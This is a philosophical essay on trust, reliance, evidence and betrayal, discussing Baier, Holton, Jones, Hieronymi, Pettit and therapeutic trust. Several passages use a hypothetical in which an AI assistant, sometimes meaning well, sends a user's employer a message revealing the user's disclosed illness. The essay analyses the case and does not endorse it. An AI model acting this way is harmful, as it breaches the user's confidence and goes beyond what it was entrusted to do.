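# Trust beyond the evidence and the feeling of betrayal in human trust in AI systems

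## The puzzle: trust, evidence and betrayal

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they depend on without a guarantee, such as a doctor, a babysitter or a stranger giving directions. Most philosophers class it as a kind of reliance with some extra ingredient, and much of the debate is about what that ingredient is. As recently as 1986, Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* of a "strange silence" on the subject among her fellow moral philosophers, although lawyers, psychologists and sociologists had discussed it.

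Two observations have shaped the discussion since: people often trust beyond their evidence, and when that trust fails, they tend to feel betrayed rather than just disappointed. Both are hard to reconcile with common views about belief and obligation, and harder still when the trusted party is an AI system that talks with its user and acts on the user's behalf.

### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to plan on its happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that a person can rely on an event while doubting that it will occur. Someone who sets an alarm clock for six and goes to sleep relies on it to ring. If the clock breaks and she misses her train, she will be disappointed and perhaps furious, but the clock has not betrayed her. Reliance is trust only if what we rely on could betray us, or at least let us down.

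People can merely rely on other people, as they do on things, without trusting them. Immanuel Kant supposedly kept such regular habits that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's good nature but has no grounds for feeling betrayed if the victim keeps the money. Baier also imagines shoppers who no longer trust the people around them after a poisoning scare but still buy food, relying on new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

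Some philosophers doubt that reliance is part of trust. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that people rely for practical reasons, such as having no better option, whereas trust does not seem to respond to such reasons. Kelsall rejects outright the view that trust involves reliance. Most of the literature keeps that view, however, and works with the form "A trusts B to do X". The question is then what A has, beyond reliance, that Kant's neighbours lacked when they relied on his regular walks to tell the time.

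Part of the answer is that "expect" has two meanings. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, a survey that opens a volume on trust and knowledge, gives the example of a couple who take turns washing the dishes. When she works late, she may expect him to do them even though it is her turn, because he usually does. This is a predictive expectation. When it is his turn, she may expect him to do them in the sense that he ought to, even while predicting that he will forget. This is a normative expectation. Kant's neighbours had only a predictive expectation. Dormandy finds widespread agreement that trust involves normative expectations, but much less agreement on whether it needs predictive ones.

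People respond to failed normative expectations with feelings such as resentment. The philosopher P. F. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and related feelings "reactive attitudes", which treat their object as answerable for what it did. Richard Holton, a later philosopher who builds on Strawson, says that being open to these attitudes towards someone means taking the "participant stance", or treating them as a responsible person and not as an object to be managed. The feeling of betrayal is also a reactive attitude, and *The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi, 2008) uses vulnerability to betrayal to distinguish trust from mere reliance.

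Hieronymi admits that "betrayal" has a somewhat technical sense here, since ordinary speakers keep the word for serious matters. Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that later writers forgot the second half. A goalkeeper whose defender fails to cover the near post feels let down, but it would be absurd to call this betrayal. An editor whose author misses a deadline is in much the same position, but if the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, "betrayal" begins to apply. The objection is a good one, because many failures by AI systems, such as giving a wrong train time, let a user down without coming close to betrayal.

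### A disclosed illness

In one case that does come near it, a user tells an AI assistant about an illness. The assistant later drafts and sends the user's employer a message that mentions the illness. In version A, the assistant had told the user, "I won't mention this." In version B, neither had said anything about confidentiality.

The silence in version B would hardly matter between friends. Baier notes that a person who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend, without any oath of secrecy, to keep them confidential and to use some discretion about when to share them. People pick up from the situation what others have entrusted to them. It is much less clear whether a user and an assistant have a relationship that could include such unspoken terms.

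In either version the user may well feel betrayed, but whether anyone betrayed the user is a further question. Feelings represent the world in a certain way, and they can be mistaken. Hieronymi describes a drama exercise in which a person lets herself fall backwards into the arms of a group. She may be convinced that they will catch her and still feel afraid, in which case she will disown the fear as irrational. A feeling is fitting when it represents its object correctly, as fear does when there is danger. On Cogley's analysis, the feeling of betrayal represents an important relationship as ruptured or violated, which disappointment does not. So it is fitting only if a violation has taken place.

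Feeling betrayed and being betrayed don't always occur together. If the assistant's message had gone to the employer purely by accident, the user's sense of betrayal might be understandable but still misplaced. The philosopher Karen Jones makes the same point about people who accidentally fail to do what others trusted them to do. A user who never learns of the message won't feel betrayed, even if the assistant or its maker did betray them. A survey can therefore establish that users feel betrayed by an AI system, but showing that the feeling is fitting requires an argument about what the system or its maker owed them.

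### Five claims that do not fit together

The remaining piece of the puzzle is evidentialism, the view that belief should be based on evidence. In 1876 the mathematician W. K. Clifford told the Metaphysical Society that it is always wrong to believe anything "upon insufficient evidence", which Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls a moralized version of evidentialism. One can accept evidentialism without the moral claim, because comfort or convenience may give a person a motive for believing something but doesn't make it more likely to be true. William James was more permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, he held that people sometimes may, and on some versions of the view sometimes must, believe without sufficient evidence.

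Whether any of this applies to trust depends on whether trust involves belief. Keren's *Trust and Belief* distinguishes two kinds of account. On a belief account, a father who trusts the babysitter to look after the children believes that she is trustworthy, or that she will look after them. On a non-belief account, he may well believe this, but he doesn't have to, because his trust consists in something else, perhaps a feeling of optimism about her or a disposition to rely on her.

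The puzzle comes from five claims, each plausible when taken alone:

1. Reasonable trust can go beyond the evidence.
2. Trust involves believing that the trusted party will come through.
3. Belief should answer to evidence alone.
4. Someone who trusted beyond the evidence can still fittingly feel betrayed.
5. A feeling of betrayal is fitting only where the trusted party owed something.

The first three claims conflict. Dormandy illustrates claim 1 with a climber who is dangling from a cliff and can be pulled up only by her bitterest enemy. She thinks the enemy will more likely than not let her fall, but she reasonably reaches for the enemy's hand, since even a one-in-five chance of rescue is better than certain death. By claim 2, if she trusts her enemy to pull her up, she believes that the enemy will do it. By claim 3, that belief is reasonable only if her evidence supports it, and her evidence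 supports the opposite. Her trust therefore includes an unreasonable belief. If an attitude that depends on an unreasonable belief cannot itself be reasonable, then her trust is unreasonable. This contradicts the judgment that her trust is reasonable, which made the case an example of claim 1.

The assumption in the last step looks weak, because trust could perhaps be reasonable as a means to an end even when the belief it involves is poorly supported. Hieronymi's argument that people cannot believe something for reasons they do not take to bear on its truth answers most of this objection. The climber has an excellent reason to grab her enemy's hand, since the enemy is her only hope. But that reason has no bearing on whether the enemy will hold on, so it cannot give her the belief that the enemy will. Claim 2 implies that without this belief she does not trust at all and is only acting as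 a trusting person would.

One could also require less of the truster. Dormandy notes that some accounts require only a probability just above one half. That would cover many everyday cases, in which the evidence favours the trusted party but is not conclusive. It would not cover the climber's case, though a critic can deny that she trusts her enemy, and Dormandy leaves that question open.

A more everyday case supports claim 1, though. Keren describes a person who hears that a trusted friend has embezzled money meant for the needy and disbelieves the accusation without weighing the evidence on each side. Many people would think less of a friend who did start weighing it. Dormandy's own defence of claim 1 is that trusting is something people do, and so can do for the sake of what is at stake. On this view, reasonable trust must be sensitive to evidence about the likely results of trusting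 and of the alternatives, and to how much those results matter. It need not rest on sufficient evidence that the trusted party will do what they are trusted to do. This explains well why the climber is right to reach out, but it does not show that she believes anything about her enemy, so the problem with claim 2 remains.

Claim 4 raises a different problem. Suppose the user with the illness doubted the assistant's discretion but confided in it anyway because there was no one else to ask. When the employer finds out, the user cannot claim never to have considered that possibility. A gambler who bets on a long shot has no complaint against the horse when it loses, so why should a user who trusted the assistant despite doubts have a complaint against it?

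The story of Judas suggests that people can complain of betrayal even if they doubted the person who betrayed them. According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Jesus knew that Judas would betray him, and it was a betrayal nonetheless. By keeping Judas among the apostles, Jesus was relying on his loyalty, and so behaving trustingly, while expecting him to be disloyal. The difference between the two kinds of expectation helps here too, because Jesus could still demand loyalty from Judas even though he could not predict it.

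Hieronymi describes someone who turns up for dinner as agreed, only to learn that the other guest had seriously doubted it. That person can fairly complain of a lack of trust. If trust shrinks as confidence shrinks, the doubting user seems to have had less trust to betray. Carter replies that a betrayal does not become worse merely because the victim was irrationally confident. This seems right, because the disclosure to the employer does the same damage whether the user had been nearly sure of the assistant's discretion or only hopeful. If so, something other than the truster's confidence must determine how serious a betrayal is.

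The natural candidate is what the trusted party owed (claim 5). Kant did not owe his neighbours punctuality, so he could not have betrayed them by sleeping in. We can usually tell what people owe each other, and an alarm clock owes nobody anything. An AI assistant is harder to place because in version A it produced words that would have put a person under an obligation, and it is disputed whether a system that produces such words owes anything as a result.

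Carr, in *Self trust within trust betrayal*, treats betrayal as an intentional violation that implies some autonomy in whoever commits it. By that standard, the assistant could betray the user only if it had something like intentions. Jones wrote in 1996, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". That leaves room for AI systems without settling which of them would qualify. Jones also counted firms among the things that have wills in the relevant sense, so the company that built the assistant might be the one that owed the user silence. The Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026) reports an argument by Alexa Alice Joubin that trust lies in connections among humans and between humans and non-human agents, and is not a simple property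 of a machine. Even if that is correct, a connection can exist without anyone owing anything, and version B depends on whether anyone does.

The main families of accounts part ways over which claim to drop:

- Belief accounts such as Hieronymi's and Keren's give up claim 1, at least for full trust.
- Non-belief accounts, including Holton's, on which trust is reliance from the participant stance, give up claim 2.
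- Accounts of belief in James's tradition give up claim 3.
- Purely predictive accounts, common in the social sciences, give up claim 4, since a failed prediction warrants only disappointment.
- Commitment accounts keep claim 5 and, in the version Katherine Hawley published in 2019, give up claim 2: the truster must believe that the trusted party has a commitment, and rely on its being met.

All of these families are compatible with claim 5, but some do little to explain it. Critics of Holton object that a readiness to feel betrayed does not show what would justify the feeling. Hawley similarly asks everyone who appeals to normative expectations when it is appropriate to have them.

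## Trust as a stance or a feeling, 1986 to 1996

Most of the positions in this debate date from 1986 to 1996, when Annette Baier, Judith Baker, Richard Holton and Karen Jones each argued for a weaker link between trust and evidence, though in different ways. Baier and Baker still assumed that trusting someone involves believing something good about them. Holton and Jones dropped that assumption, and with it claim 2 of the puzzle.

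### Relying on goodwill

For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on that person's goodwill towards oneself, rather than on their habits, fears or hope of profit. Both kinds of reliance can be present at once. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper's interest in profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want them unharmed. Baier briefly defines trust as accepted vulnerability to ill will, or a lack of goodwill, that is possible but not expected.

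This vulnerability comes from the discretion people give to others. Baier compares trusting to entrusting, in which A leaves B to look after something A cares about and B has some freedom to decide how. A householder can't give the plumber a list of acceptable methods, because only a competent plumber could write one. This freedom also lets a plumber who has botched the job, or worked against the customer's interests, pass off the result as an honest attempt. People who trust therefore often lack evidence about what the trusted party has done, as well as about what it will do.

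Baier holds that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. By the weaker condition, a traveller who knows nothing about a stranger can reasonably trust the stranger's directions if nothing suggests malice. Infants accept food from adults before they could have any evidence about those adults. Baier thinks some trust must be innate, since otherwise it would be a miracle that anyone ever began to trust. But none of this permits trust against the evidence. Baier also thinks most adults cannot trust at will and cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" until they have some cause to. She makes an exception for promises, which let people decide to trust a stranger on a limited matter for a limited time.

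Baier's best-known remark, "Trust is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots," comes from her discussion of a moral test, though it seems to push trust further away from evidence. She proposes that a trust relationship is decent only if it could survive each party's learning what the other relies on. A marriage fails the test if the husband counts on his wife's fear of revenge, but will probably pass if it rests on love. Baier warns against applying the test where no distrust exists yet, because the inspection can itself damage a healthy relationship.

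Keren reports that later philosophers used Baier's remark to separate trust from belief. They argued that going over good evidence for a belief tends to strengthen it, whereas going over one's reasons for trusting someone tends to weaken the trust. Baier's remark gives this argument less support than it appears to. In her discussion, trust may not survive the slow and sometimes painful process in which two people discover what each relies on in the other. Someone who privately recalls a friend's long record of honesty will hardly trust her less for it. Keren counts Baier among those who took trust to involve belief. In her 1991 Tanner Lectures, Baier describes trust as a matter of thought, feeling and will, including a usually implicit belief in the other's goodwill and competence.

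Baier explains betrayal by appealing to goodwill. If A relied only on B's habits, a failure shows only that those habits have changed, but if A relied on B's goodwill, it may show that B never cared about A as A supposed. Betrayal doesn't require a contract. Baier imagines a plumber with a secret grudge who plants explosives in her basement. Nobody would think to write a clause against that, and she would not sue him for breach of contract, but he would have wronged her and abused her trust.

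Some of Baier's other examples suggest that trust involves more than relying on someone's goodwill. A babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. A stranger in a library grabs a reader from behind, harmlessly, to teach her to be more careful. Both mean well, but they violate trust by going beyond what anyone entrusted to them. The same complaint would apply to an AI assistant that told its user's employer about the user's illness in the hope of getting the user some leave.

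Holton objects to Baier that a confidence trickster also relies on the victim's goodwill, yet does not trust the victim. Baier's moral test would condemn the trickster, because his scheme collapses once the victim learns what he is relying on. But the test judges whether trust is decent, and the trickster doesn't trust at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Cogley's repair, which is that trusting someone includes believing that the person *owes* one goodwill. The trickster doesn't believe this. The repair handles the case, but it uses the obligation to explain much of what Baier had explained by goodwill.

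### Disbelieving the charge against a friend

Baier's traveller has to stop trusting once there are good grounds for expecting ill will, but Judith Baker's *Trust and Rationality* (1987) describes people who keep trusting. When others accuse a friend of a crime, the person who trusts that friend doesn't regard as evidence what everyone else does. She assumes that some explanation will clear her friend, though she doesn't refuse to listen or suppress the facts.

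Many well-founded beliefs also resist contrary reports. A chemist may dismiss an odd result because hundreds of earlier results contradict it. But as Keren points out, people who disbelieve a charge against a friend, as in the embezzlement case, often don't have much evidence that the charge is false.

Baker accepted that the loyal friend in this case believes in her friend's innocence. According to Keren, she suggested that the case should make us reconsider our standards for rational belief. She thus gave up claim 3 of the puzzle and kept claim 2. Later writers, unlike Baker, cite the case against belief accounts of trust.

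A loyal friend may be right to discount an accusation that would convince a stranger, because years of friendship have taught her a good deal about the accused person's character. An evidentialist can accept this, since the friend has more evidence than the stranger does. Baker's suggestion is more radical if the friendship itself, apart from anything learned through it, can make belief in the person's innocence reasonable. That is hard to accept, because being my friend does not make someone less likely to have taken the money. Loyalty may be a good reason to stand by an accused friend, or to hear their side first, but one can do both while unsure of their innocence. Keren tries to keep both the disbelief in the accusation and the ordinary standard for belief by arguing that trust gives people a reason not to weigh the evidence for themselves.

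The case suggests why the loyal friend would be so hurt to learn that the other woman was guilty. She would have been wrong because of the friendship, and the guilty woman would have let her stay wrong, whereas a chemist whose theory fails has only made a mistake about the world.

### Deciding to trust

Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) holds that trusting a person means relying on them from within the participant stance. Someone who relies on another person in this way is ready to feel betrayed if that person fails, and grateful if they come through. As Keren reports the view, neither the reliance nor the stance requires believing that the other person is trustworthy or will do what they are trusted to do.

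Holton describes cases in which people seem to decide to trust. One is the drama exercise of falling backwards into a group's arms, which Holton calls a trust circle. The person about to fall may have no settled opinion on whether the group will catch her, but she can still decide to trust them and let go. In another case, a shopkeeper learns that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft and has to decide whether to trust him with the till. The shopkeeper might trust him without believing he is trustworthy, perhaps because trust seems the best way to bring him back into the moral community.

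The disagreement with Baier, who had denied that people can trust at will, is smaller than it looks. A member of the drama class already treats the others as responsible people, as most of us treat most people most of the time. She only has to decide whether to fall, and she can do that at will, without first making herself feel confident.

In the third case, a climber can grab either a rope or her partner's hand and thinks them equally secure. Holton says she may still have a reason to prefer the hand, because trusting her partner moves their relationship a little further forward. Her evidence favours neither option, so this reason can settle the choice even though it has no bearing on how likely the hand is to hold. The case supports the claim that some good reasons for trusting a person are not evidence that the person will come through. It does not show that people may reasonably trust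 in the face of serious evidence of danger, since the same reason would look frivolous if the rope were much safer.

A philosopher who thinks, as *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* does, that trust does not respond to practical reasons will dispute even this. She will say that the climber has a reason to take her partner's hand, but that the climber either trusted her partner already or did not. Holton can answer that the climber was already prepared to treat her partner as answerable, and needed only to put her weight on the hand for this to become trust.

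Dormandy's example of a climber who can be saved only by her bitterest enemy is a good test of Baier's and Holton's definitions. On Baier's, the climber does not trust her enemy, because she expects ill will. On Holton's, she trusts her enemy if she would feel betrayed at being dropped, but merely relies on her enemy if she would only think it typical. Holton's answer seems about right, and it shows how he can allow trust against the odds without calling every desperate gamble trust.

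Holton also discusses trust in what people say. He argues that when a friend tells us something and we decide to trust her, we come to believe it without first having to believe that she is reliable. Keren asks why trust should lead to belief every time if the truster has no view about the speaker's honesty. The question is fair, and Holton's account is more convincing for the drama class than for testimony, because believing what someone says is not an action like falling into her arms.

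### Optimism that filters the evidence

In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), Jones agrees with Holton that trust does not require belief, but describes it as a feeling of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. The truster also expects that the thought of being counted on will move the other person "directly and favorably" (quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, 2025).

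The optimism Jones describes guides attention, as an emotion does, and is not a prediction. A frightened walker notices every noise behind her and misses the families picnicking nearby. Jones argues that optimism about someone likewise restricts what we infer about how she is likely to act and makes us interpret her selectively, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust. If a friend we trust is late, for example, we are quicker to blame traffic than indifference.

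This offers a mechanism for what Baker described. The loyal friend's optimism makes an innocent explanation seem obvious, so she discounts the accusation without weighing it. A feeling shapes which beliefs she forms, so she needs no special standard of rational belief. In the later *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) places trust, like emotion, between the cognitive and the non-cognitive, and observes that people's trust in themselves may lag behind their judgement. For example, a person can conclude that her self-doubt was unfounded and still doubt herself.

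On Jones's account, trust exceeds the evidence in two ways. A person can be optimistic without enough evidence to support a belief that the other will come through, and her optimism then reduces the effect of contrary evidence. Keren notes that Jones counts it as a virtue of the account that evidence does not settle whether trust is rational, although it normally settles whether a belief is. But selective interpretation of evidence explains only why trust persists. It sustains trust equally well in someone whose partner is stealing from her, and Jones accepts that it leaves people open to deception. Whether the trust is reasonable has to depend on something else. If fear is fitting only where there is danger, optimism about someone's goodwill should be fitting only where that person has goodwill. Evidence of goodwill then matters, even if trust may require less of it than belief does.

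Failure is also more personal on Jones's account than on Baier's, because the truster expects the other person to treat her dependence itself as a reason to act. If the other person knows she is depending on them and lets her down anyway, she learns how little that reason mattered to them. This would explain why such a failure can hurt even when it does her no other harm.

The trickster is still a problem. A man who invents a story about a stranded child is optimistic about his victim's kindness and expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, which is how the trick works. He seems to satisfy Jones's definition without trusting anyone. The obvious remedy is again Cogley's proposal that the truster must also think the goodwill is owed.

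Goodwill was hard to define. Critics objected that people trust strangers without presuming that the strangers feel friendly toward them. In 1996 Jones answered by broadening "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness and benevolence as well as friendliness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2012 she worried that this broader notion was a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, and she stopped explaining trust in terms of goodwill. She still held that trustworthy people respond to the fact that someone is counting on them.

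*Limits of trust in medical AI* objects that AI systems, unlike human clinicians, have no goodwill towards us and no motivation to act in our interests. If so, a patient who is optimistic about a diagnostic system's goodwill is mistaken, but she may still trust the system, just as a trickster's victims can trust him even though he has no goodwill towards them. Baier and Jones describe trust as an attitude, and people can have that attitude towards things that don't deserve it.

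### When is the feeling of betrayal fitting?

Holton needs no assumption about goodwill, since he identifies trust partly by what the truster is ready to feel. But a person can feel betrayed when no one has betrayed them. Suppose the woman standing behind you in the trust circle faints just as you let go. You relied on her, treated her as a responsible person, and were ready to feel betrayed if she let you fall, so on Holton's account you trusted her, which seems correct. But she did not betray you, and if you feel betrayed before you turn round and see her on the floor, your feeling is unfitting.

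Strawson noticed that when we accept a plea such as "She didn't mean to", we see no reason to resent that particular injury, but we still treat the person as responsible. Holton could therefore reply that to trust is to be ready to feel betrayed *unless the other person has an excuse*. That handles the fainting, but we now have to know what counts as an excuse. Checking her phone would not excuse her, because people in a trust circle are supposed to be paying attention, whereas checking a phone at a bus stop would need no excuse. We can't learn what people are supposed to do from the readiness to feel betrayed, so we can't use it to decide which failures are betrayals.

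The same gap appears when the trusted party is an AI system. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) still builds its account of honesty on Baier's and Holton's distinction between trust and reliance. It takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person, and notes that the participant attitudes some researchers take towards their own AI systems may be correct or incorrect. The user who told an assistant about an illness could rely on its discretion and be ready to feel betrayed whether it had promised to say nothing (version A) or not (version B). On Holton's account, that user would trust the assistant in both versions, but the account leaves open whether feeling betrayed would be fitting in either.

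Katherine Hawley raises a different difficulty, which is that we can rely on someone to do something, and take the participant stance towards them, without trusting them to do it. In her example, a woman relies on her partner to cook dinner because he usually does. She takes the participant stance towards him and would hold him to account for many things. If she comes home to an empty table on an evening when he hadn't agreed to cook, she may be hungry and annoyed, but he hasn't betrayed her.

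Holton has an answer to this as well. On his account, the truster must take the participant stance towards the particular reliance, not just towards the person, so the woman would have to be ready to feel betrayed over this dinner. She isn't, so she does not trust her partner to cook. This verdict is right, but Holton reaches it only by appeal to her feelings, and she has a reason for those feelings, since her partner hadn't taken on the job. If he had told her that morning that he would cook, she could reasonably have felt let down, and what he had said would have made the difference.

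Margaret Urban Walker's account of trust in *Moral Repair* (2006) includes this reason. Trust involves relying on people to act as they should, so it includes a normative expectation, in which the truster expects something *of* them. This explains both difficult cases. We expect of people in a trust circle that they will pay attention, but not that they will never faint. The woman expects that her partner will cook but does not expect it of him. Walker's account also allows for trust in strangers without assuming that they have friendly feelings. On her account, much of our trust is a default assumption that the people around us will behave acceptably, which we seldom notice until someone violates it.

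Normative expectations can go beyond the evidence, as in the story of Judas, but they are not enough for trust. A shopkeeper who watches a known thief on a security camera still holds him to the expectation that he won't steal, but doesn't trust him, because the shopkeeper is relying on the camera.

Walker's proposal improves on a bare readiness to feel betrayed, and some later philosophers go further and deny that this readiness is part of trust at all. But people can be as wrong about what others ought to do as about what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions unwelcome trust, where we don't mind someone being optimistic about our goodwill but do object to their counting on us. A neighbour who has come to expect daily lifts to work may feel betrayed when the lifts stop, and may have had no right to expect them. Hawley's question of when such expectations are appropriate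 applies to the neighbour as much as to the user of an AI assistant.

In 1986 Baier suggested a partial answer, that in proper trust the trusted party has had some opportunity to accept the trust or to warn the truster off. This would help with the neighbour if the driver never had a chance to say that the lifts were a favour and not an arrangement. It doesn't work for the strangers in Baier's library. They have agreed to nothing and may not have noticed the reader walking in, yet she can rightly expect them to leave her in peace.

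## Trusting someone in order to make them trustworthy, 1995 to 2022

Holton's shopkeeper, who lets an employee convicted of theft work the till, may hope that trusting the man will help to make him honest. H. J. N. Horsburgh had already named this "therapeutic trust" in *The ethics of trust* (1960), meaning trust given in the hope of making the other person more trustworthy. It seems to support claim 1 of the puzzle, that reasonable trust can go beyond the evidence, because the shopkeeper's evidence concerns how the employee behaved before anyone trusted him, and trusting him may change how he behaves.

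### Why trust might change someone

Philip Pettit explains this in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) by saying that people want others to think well of them. When the shopkeeper visibly relies on the employee, he shows the employee and any onlookers that he thinks the man reliable. The employee will lose that good opinion if he steals, which gives him a new motive for honesty that can work even if he has no particular loyalty to the shop.

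In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, Pettit (2004) builds this effect into the definition of trust. To trust someone in the full sense is to let them see that one is relying on them, expecting that this will give them more reason to prove reliable. A person might expect this because she believes the other is already trustworthy, wants esteem, or both. Pettit argues that people who know each other only through the Internet cannot rationally be confident of either belief, because their identities are hidden and someone who can discard a username has little esteem to lose.

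The esteem has to seem genuine, however. If the employee realises that the shopkeeper thinks he is likely to steal and trusts him only to reform him, the employee has no good opinion to keep.

Paul Faulkner (2007, 2011) finds the reason in the truster's dependence. Keren's *Knowledge on Affective Trust* (2012) explains that Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust, which rests on a normative expectation. In affective trust, the truster also presumes that the trusted person will recognise this dependence and be moved by it. Jones had described a similar expectation, but as part of a feeling of optimism. Faulkner's presumption is closer to something a person can adopt at will, and it doesn't require believing that the other person is trustworthy.

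Faulkner illustrates the need for such a reason with the Trust Game, an economics experiment. An investor has £10 and can give any part of it to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the gift by four, and the second player decides how much to return. If the investor gives everything, the second player holds £40 and can keep it all. An investor who expects that will give nothing, so she needs some reason to think the other player will cooperate. According to Faulkner, trust can supply one, because an investor who trusts the other player presumes that he will see how exposed she is and treat that as a reason to pay her back.

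Faulkner is mainly concerned with believing what people say. He argues that affective trust can make it reasonable to accept someone's word, as he summarizes in Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues (2012), *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust*. Keren doubts that a presumption can make this reasonable. A judge presumes a defendant innocent because the law requires it, and that requirement gives the judge no reason to believe the defendant is innocent.

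Faulkner also argues that when a speaker is trustworthy, the listener's trust is itself evidence for what the speaker says. Keren answers by imagining cancer patients whose desire to survive both improves their chances and causes them to believe they will survive. The desire is then evidence that they will survive, but a patient who believes because of the desire has not based her belief on that evidence. She would believe the same thing even if the desire made no difference to her chances.

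This is a serious objection to the idea that trust can justify itself without the truster's noticing, but it doesn't apply to a patient who has read a study showing that the desire improves survival. She can count her desire as evidence, as she would a good blood test. A truster can likewise take account of what trust does to people, provided she has some evidence of it.

McGeer was not satisfied with Pettit's explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, and her *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008) appeals to hope. On her account, a person who trusts hopefully shows the other what they could be, and the other may start to see themselves that way and try to live up to it. This avoids the difficulty about genuine esteem, because a person can hope while openly admitting doubt. The shopkeeper can tell the employee, "I'm not sure you'll manage, but I think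 you could," and this may encourage him.

McGeer and Pettit combined their approaches in *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017). They argue that trusting someone can give them an extra reason to do what they are trusted to do, and can also make them better at responding to such reasons. An employee who had always given in to temptation might find that he can resist it when someone is counting on him.

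### Lending the car

An example with invented numbers shows how this bears on evidence. Two parents are deciding whether to lend their teenage son the car for a weekend. If they fit a tracker and keep ringing him, the chance he will drive carefully is 0.4, because he resents the tracker and takes risks it doesn't record. If they hand him the keys and say they are counting on him, the chance is 0.7.

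On past weekends his parents always watched him, and he drove carefully on four out of ten. From this record alone they would forecast 0.4, and 0.7 would seem to go well beyond their evidence. But the record covers only weekends when they watched him. They need the chance that he will drive carefully *given that they trust him*, and they may have evidence about that too. Perhaps his older sister became more careful once they stopped checking on her, or he has reliably looked after a neighbour's dog unsupervised.

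If they then learned that teenagers like him drive no better when their parents trust them, they would have to return to 0.4, however much they wanted to trust him. The forecast of 0.7 is therefore evidence-responsive. It goes beyond the evidence about his past driving but not beyond the evidence as a whole, so the case supports claim 1 less than it first seemed to. It also doesn't count against claim 3, that belief should depend on evidence alone.

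Parents who see a 0.7 chance that their son will drive carefully still do not fully believe that he will. Their forecast would, however, satisfy an account of trust that requires only a probability above one half.

Trusting him more also would not make it reasonable for them to be certain that he will drive carefully. Suppose he can tell how confident they really are, and the chance that he drives carefully rises steadily from 0.4 when they have no confidence in him to 0.7 when they have complete confidence. If *c* is their confidence, the chance is 0.4 + 0.3*c*. Complete confidence would be too high, since the chance would then be only 0.7. Their confidence is accurate only if *c* = 0.4 + 0.3*c*, which gives a *c* of about 0.57.

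Whether to lend the car is a separate question that depends on the stakes. Suppose a careful weekend gains the family 10 points, a careless one loses 15, and keeping the car at home is worth 0. Lending it with trust has an expected value of (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 15) = 2.5, while lending it with the tracker has an expected value of (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 15) = −5. The parents should therefore lend it without the tracker. If a careless weekend lost 30 points, the expected value of lending it with trust would be −2, and they should keep the car at home. The probability that their son will be careful if trusted is 0.7 in both cases. The stakes give the parents reasons to lend the car or keep it, but those reasons do not bear on whether he will come through, as Hieronymi argues about the value of trust generally.

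Trust has this effect only if the son knows about it and cares. If his parents take the tracker off without telling him, he will think they are still watching, and the chance stays at 0.4. It also stays at 0.4 if he knows that they trust him but doesn't care about their opinion, their dependence on him or their hopes for him. Trusting the car's brakes doesn't make them more reliable, because brakes can't know about the trust or care about it.

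### Betrayal when failure was half expected

Suppose the parents lend their son the car and he dents it while racing a friend. They had thought there was a three-in-ten chance of something like this. Has he betrayed them, or did they take a gamble and lose?

Hieronymi distinguishes full-fledged trust, which includes the belief that the other person will come through, from entrusting something to a person despite doubts. She compares two cases in which someone tells a friend a secret. In the first, the teller is fully confident in the friend. In the second, she has doubts but tells the secret anyway, perhaps to build trust between them. The friend gives the secret away both times, for the same reasons. To keep the wrong equal, Hieronymi adds that the friend reasonably believes each time that the teller is fully confident in her.

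In Hieronymi's view, the confident teller suffers the greater betrayal, because the friend has broken her trust as well as disclosed what she confided. The doubtful teller had "less trust to betray" and can console herself that she knowingly took the risk. By this measure, the parents trusted their son only in part, and beyond that they entrusted the car to him without trusting him. Doubt does not rule out betrayal on Hieronymi's account, since she accepts that a politician can betray people who never trusted him at all, though he does not then betray their trust.

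McGeer, by contrast, thinks trust is more substantial when it goes beyond what the evidence supports, since someone with ample proof of a friend's discretion hardly needs to trust her. If she is right, the teller who had doubts gave the friend at least as much trust to betray as the confident teller did.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "trust". Hieronymi measures trust by the truster's confidence, though she recognises a looser use on which a person who risks a great deal on someone they doubt trusts them a great deal. But in her own comparison, the friend does the same wrong to the doubtful teller as to the confident one. The additional harm to the confident teller is the loss of a belief about her friend that she valued.

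In *Therapeutic trust*, Carter (2022) also rejects Hieronymi's ranking. If someone asks a sixteen-year-old nephew with no record of responsibility to look after the house, and the nephew learns of their doubts, he can fairly complain, "But you don't really trust me." Carter points out that he could just as fairly be grateful to someone who trusted him without being sure of him. Hieronymi allows for both reactions. She says people who think the doubts reasonable may welcome the chance to earn trust, while people who think them unreasonable may resent the trust as a high-handed attempt to improve them. Such resentment is a practical problem for therapeutic trust, since a nephew who feels patronised may take less care of the house.

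Others side with Hieronymi for different reasons. Morin-Martel (2026) argues in *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude* that trust with belief expresses respect for the other person's character, and that therapeutic trust lacks this moral value even when it is useful. Faulkner (2014) argues in *The practical rationality of trust* that having a goal is not enough for trust. In his view, people act *out of* trust, which commits them to reasoning from a trusting view of the situation. Parents who lent the car only to build their son's character would not meet this standard, but parents who also based their plans on how he would respond to being relied on might.

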